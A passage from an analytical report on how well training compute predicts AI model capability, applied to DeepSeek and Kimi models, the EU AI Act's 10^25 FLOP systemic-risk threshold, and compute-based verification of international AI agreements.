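The same spread gives the chance that compute ranks two models in the wrong order. The figures below assume that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the two models have the same release date and equally good developers:

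| Compute of the larger model relative to the smaller | Chance that the smaller model is better |
|---|---|
| 2× | 37% |
| 3× | 30% |
| 10× | 13% |
| 100× | 1% |

R1 roughly matched o1 with an estimated tenth of the training compute. On these figures, a result like this should occur about one time in eight, so it was unusual but not extraordinary. If the gap were a hundredfold, the model with more compute would almost certainly be better.

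### The formula applied to DeepSeek

The published coefficients can be used to predict individual models' scores. These predictions use the period and developer effects as well as compute:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8 × 10²³ | 15% | 30% |
| GPT-4.5 | 4 × 10²⁷ (estimated) | 90% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3, counting all parameters | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 55% | 73% |
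| DeepSeek-V3, counting active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 31% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, before post-training | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 71% |

V3 appears twice because Mertens and colleagues seem to have overstated its compute. Their appendix gives 10^25.8 FLOP, a figure based on V3's total parameters instead of its active ones. This makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is also not statistically distinguishable from 1.

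With the correct compute, the formula predicts 31% for V3, which scored 73%, far outside the error band. Part of the error comes from the formula itself, which also predicted only half of Llama 2's score. Most of the 809 models are small, and compute seems to affect scores differently in large ones. In a separate fit to the larger models from major developers, tenfold compute adds only 0.47. That fit predicts 50% for V3, still 23 points too low.

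V4-Pro came out more than a year after the data ends, so the formula does not account for later progress. If efficiency has improved 3× a year since then, the prediction rises from 40% to 53%, still below the actual score of 71%. An observer using this formula would have underestimated DeepSeek both times, so the band of 55–82% is better read as the minimum error to expect than as a safe margin.

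The band could be wider still for reasoning models, which include nearly all of the recent Chinese flagships. The researchers left out ten such models, including o1, because they had no data on the computation those models use while answering. Mathematics is also less predictable. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a set of competition problems, the spread between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

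### What would narrow the band

A more exact compute figure would hardly improve the prediction, because a 30% error in compute changes a predicted score of 70% by only about two points. Larger mistakes can matter. For a model built like V3, counting all the parameters of the mixture-of-experts model instead of only its active ones would raise a prediction of 70% to 86%.

The release date is more useful. Over the study period, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, so an observer who mistook a late-2024 model for an early-2023 one would be wrong by that factor. Knowing the developer can help even more, because the most efficient of the ten main developers was about 27 times as efficient as the least. But a company's past efficiency is only a rough guide to its next model, given the 41-fold spread within companies.

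Much of that remaining spread probably comes from post-training and distillation. Both can make a model much more capable while adding little to its recorded compute, as happened with Alibaba's July 2025 update to Qwen3 and the models distilled from R1. After training compute, an inspector should therefore ask first how much post-training the model had and whether it was distilled from a stronger model.

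### V4-Pro and K3 at the European threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes, from training compute alone, that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open-weight developers lose the exemptions they otherwise have.

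V4-Pro's pre-training falls just short of the threshold, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so whether the model as a whole passes it depends on what else counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and give these examples:

| Counts towards the threshold | Need not count |
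|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the finished model |
| Generating training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating training data that is public |
| Training any earlier model whose weights the new one starts from | Training a teacher model used in distillation |
| | Training reward models |
| | Experiments that only taught the engineers something |

V4-Pro is 3 × 10²³ FLOP short of the 10²⁵ threshold. At the 8 FLOP per active parameter per token used earlier for R1's reinforcement learning, about 760 billion tokens of post-training would make up the difference. DeepSeek hasn't said how many tokens it used. Much of the post-training went into specialist models that later served as teachers, and DeepSeek can leave their training out under the guidelines. But it would have to count the compute V4-Pro used to generate its own answers during distillation,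 as well as the compute for attention. If attention added even a quarter of the share it added for V3, V4-Pro would pass 10²⁵.

With the guidelines' 30% margin of error, an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP means the true value could be from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵, so it could fall above or below the 10²⁵ threshold. The European Commission also offers the 6ND rule as a shortcut, but only for some dense models, and with N as total parameters. A provider that misapplied it to V4-Pro would report 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than thirty times the threshold.

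Kimi K3 is difficult for a different reason, since Moonshot has not published the number of training tokens. Anyone can download the model, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes details of its design from the released configuration file, but such files don't record how much text a model was trained on. If Moonshot used only as many tokens as it reported in *Kimi K2*, K3's pre-training compute would match V4-Pro's, which is just below the threshold. Moonshot probably used more tokens for such a large model, and post-training adds further compute, so K3 is very likely above the threshold.

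The threshold can still place a less capable model above it and a more capable one below. V4-Pro is at the threshold, but the updated V4-Flash, which overtook it on independent tests, needed only a quarter of the threshold compute for pre-training. V4.1-Flash, which is also more capable than V4-Pro and replaced it in DeepSeek's own service, needed less than half. The exemption for teacher models makes such cases more likely, because a developer can put most of the compute into a teacher and release only the student.

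The law automatically covers models above a compute threshold, but tests can correct the result. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is not among the most capable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

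However, the guidelines for counting compute do not bind providers. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models.

### Should a threshold fall or rise?

Better methods are an argument for lowering the threshold every year. If 10²⁵ FLOP was enough for a worrying level of capability in 2023, the same level now takes less compute. Mertens and colleagues found that, at the bottom of the range, the compute of the smallest model to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included.

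The growth of the largest training runs is an argument for raising the compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the largest run would grow 4.6× a year, and that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold would then cover far more models than regulators intended, many of them far from the frontier.

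The right direction depends on what the rule is for. A rule against a particular danger, such as help with cyberattacks, has to follow the compute needed for that capability, which is falling. A rule for the most advanced models has to follow the frontier. The AI Act is of the second kind, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models'. The two aims have already moved a very long way apart:

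| What the threshold should track | Yearly change | Value at the end of 2026, starting from 10²⁵ at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed capability, if efficiency improves 3× a year | divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| A fixed capability, if efficiency improves 10× a year | divide by 10 | 1 × 10²² |
| The largest training runs | multiply by 4.6 | 9.7 × 10²⁶ |

Neither lowering nor raising the threshold works well. At 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, the rule would cover Qwen3-30B-A3B and probably hundreds of other models. In May 2025, Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models that were likely above 10²³. The 10²² value is below even the 10²³ that the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. At 9.7 × 10²⁶, the rule would miss every Chinese model discussed here, including K3, although outside testers place the best of them only months behind the frontier.

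The pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on their own companies, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising it, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the Commission gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which it would need to designate an efficient model below the threshold. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a new figure, although tens of models were about to pass the old one, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

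The strongest argument for keeping a compute threshold is that nobody has reached the frontier without a great deal of compute. A model almost never beats a rival trained with a hundred times as much compute, so a threshold set well below the frontier can safely exclude thousands of small models from close attention. Moonshot's decision to scale up pre-training for K3 suggests that Chinese developers also think scale matters at the frontier. A threshold is much worse at sorting models whose training compute differs by less than a factor of ten, as is probably the case for V4-Pro, K3 and several of their American rivals.

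### What an arms-control inspector would have to assume

Some proposals for international agreements on AI also rely on compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a limit on pre-training compute, which they chose as a stand-in for risk because it is easier to define than safety. Inspectors would first locate the chips, by visiting data centres or through devices built into the chips. Each data centre would then keep a record of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the work. A country complies if its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

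That last step requires an assumption about efficiency. On H800 chips at V3's 35% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8 million chip-hours, so inspectors could tolerate somewhat less than 8 million unexplained chip-hours. If efficiency improves 3× a year, two years later a run of 0.9 million chip-hours would produce an equally capable model. The treaty would then have to lower its limit, and inspectors would have to account for the chips nine times as precisely.

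The size of the sites that need watching shrinks in the same way. Scher and Thiergart suggest excluding data centres that are too small for a large training run, but warn that several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each could work together. A single site with 5,000 H800 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 67 days:

| | Time for 5,000 H800 chips to reach the same capability |
|---|---|
| Now | 67 days |
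| A year later, at 3× a year | 22 days |
| A year later, at 20× a year | 3 days |

The last row uses 20×, Scher's later estimate of the catch-up rate, which is the relevant rate for a country secretly trying to match a model already in use elsewhere. At that rate, inspectors would soon have to monitor sites with a few hundred chips.

Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, and say that agreements may later have to cover post-training and running models as well as pre-training. For example, a limit on pre-training would not cover the large reinforcement learning run behind MiniMax's M4.

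One proposal is for countries to test each other's models directly, which requires no assumption about efficiency. The inspected country would have to prove that the model under test is the one it uses, and the chips would need a protected area where only software approved by both sides can run. Existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government, and the tests are immature. Until both improve, an inspector can measure compute more reliably than capability, even though the agreement is meant to limit capability.
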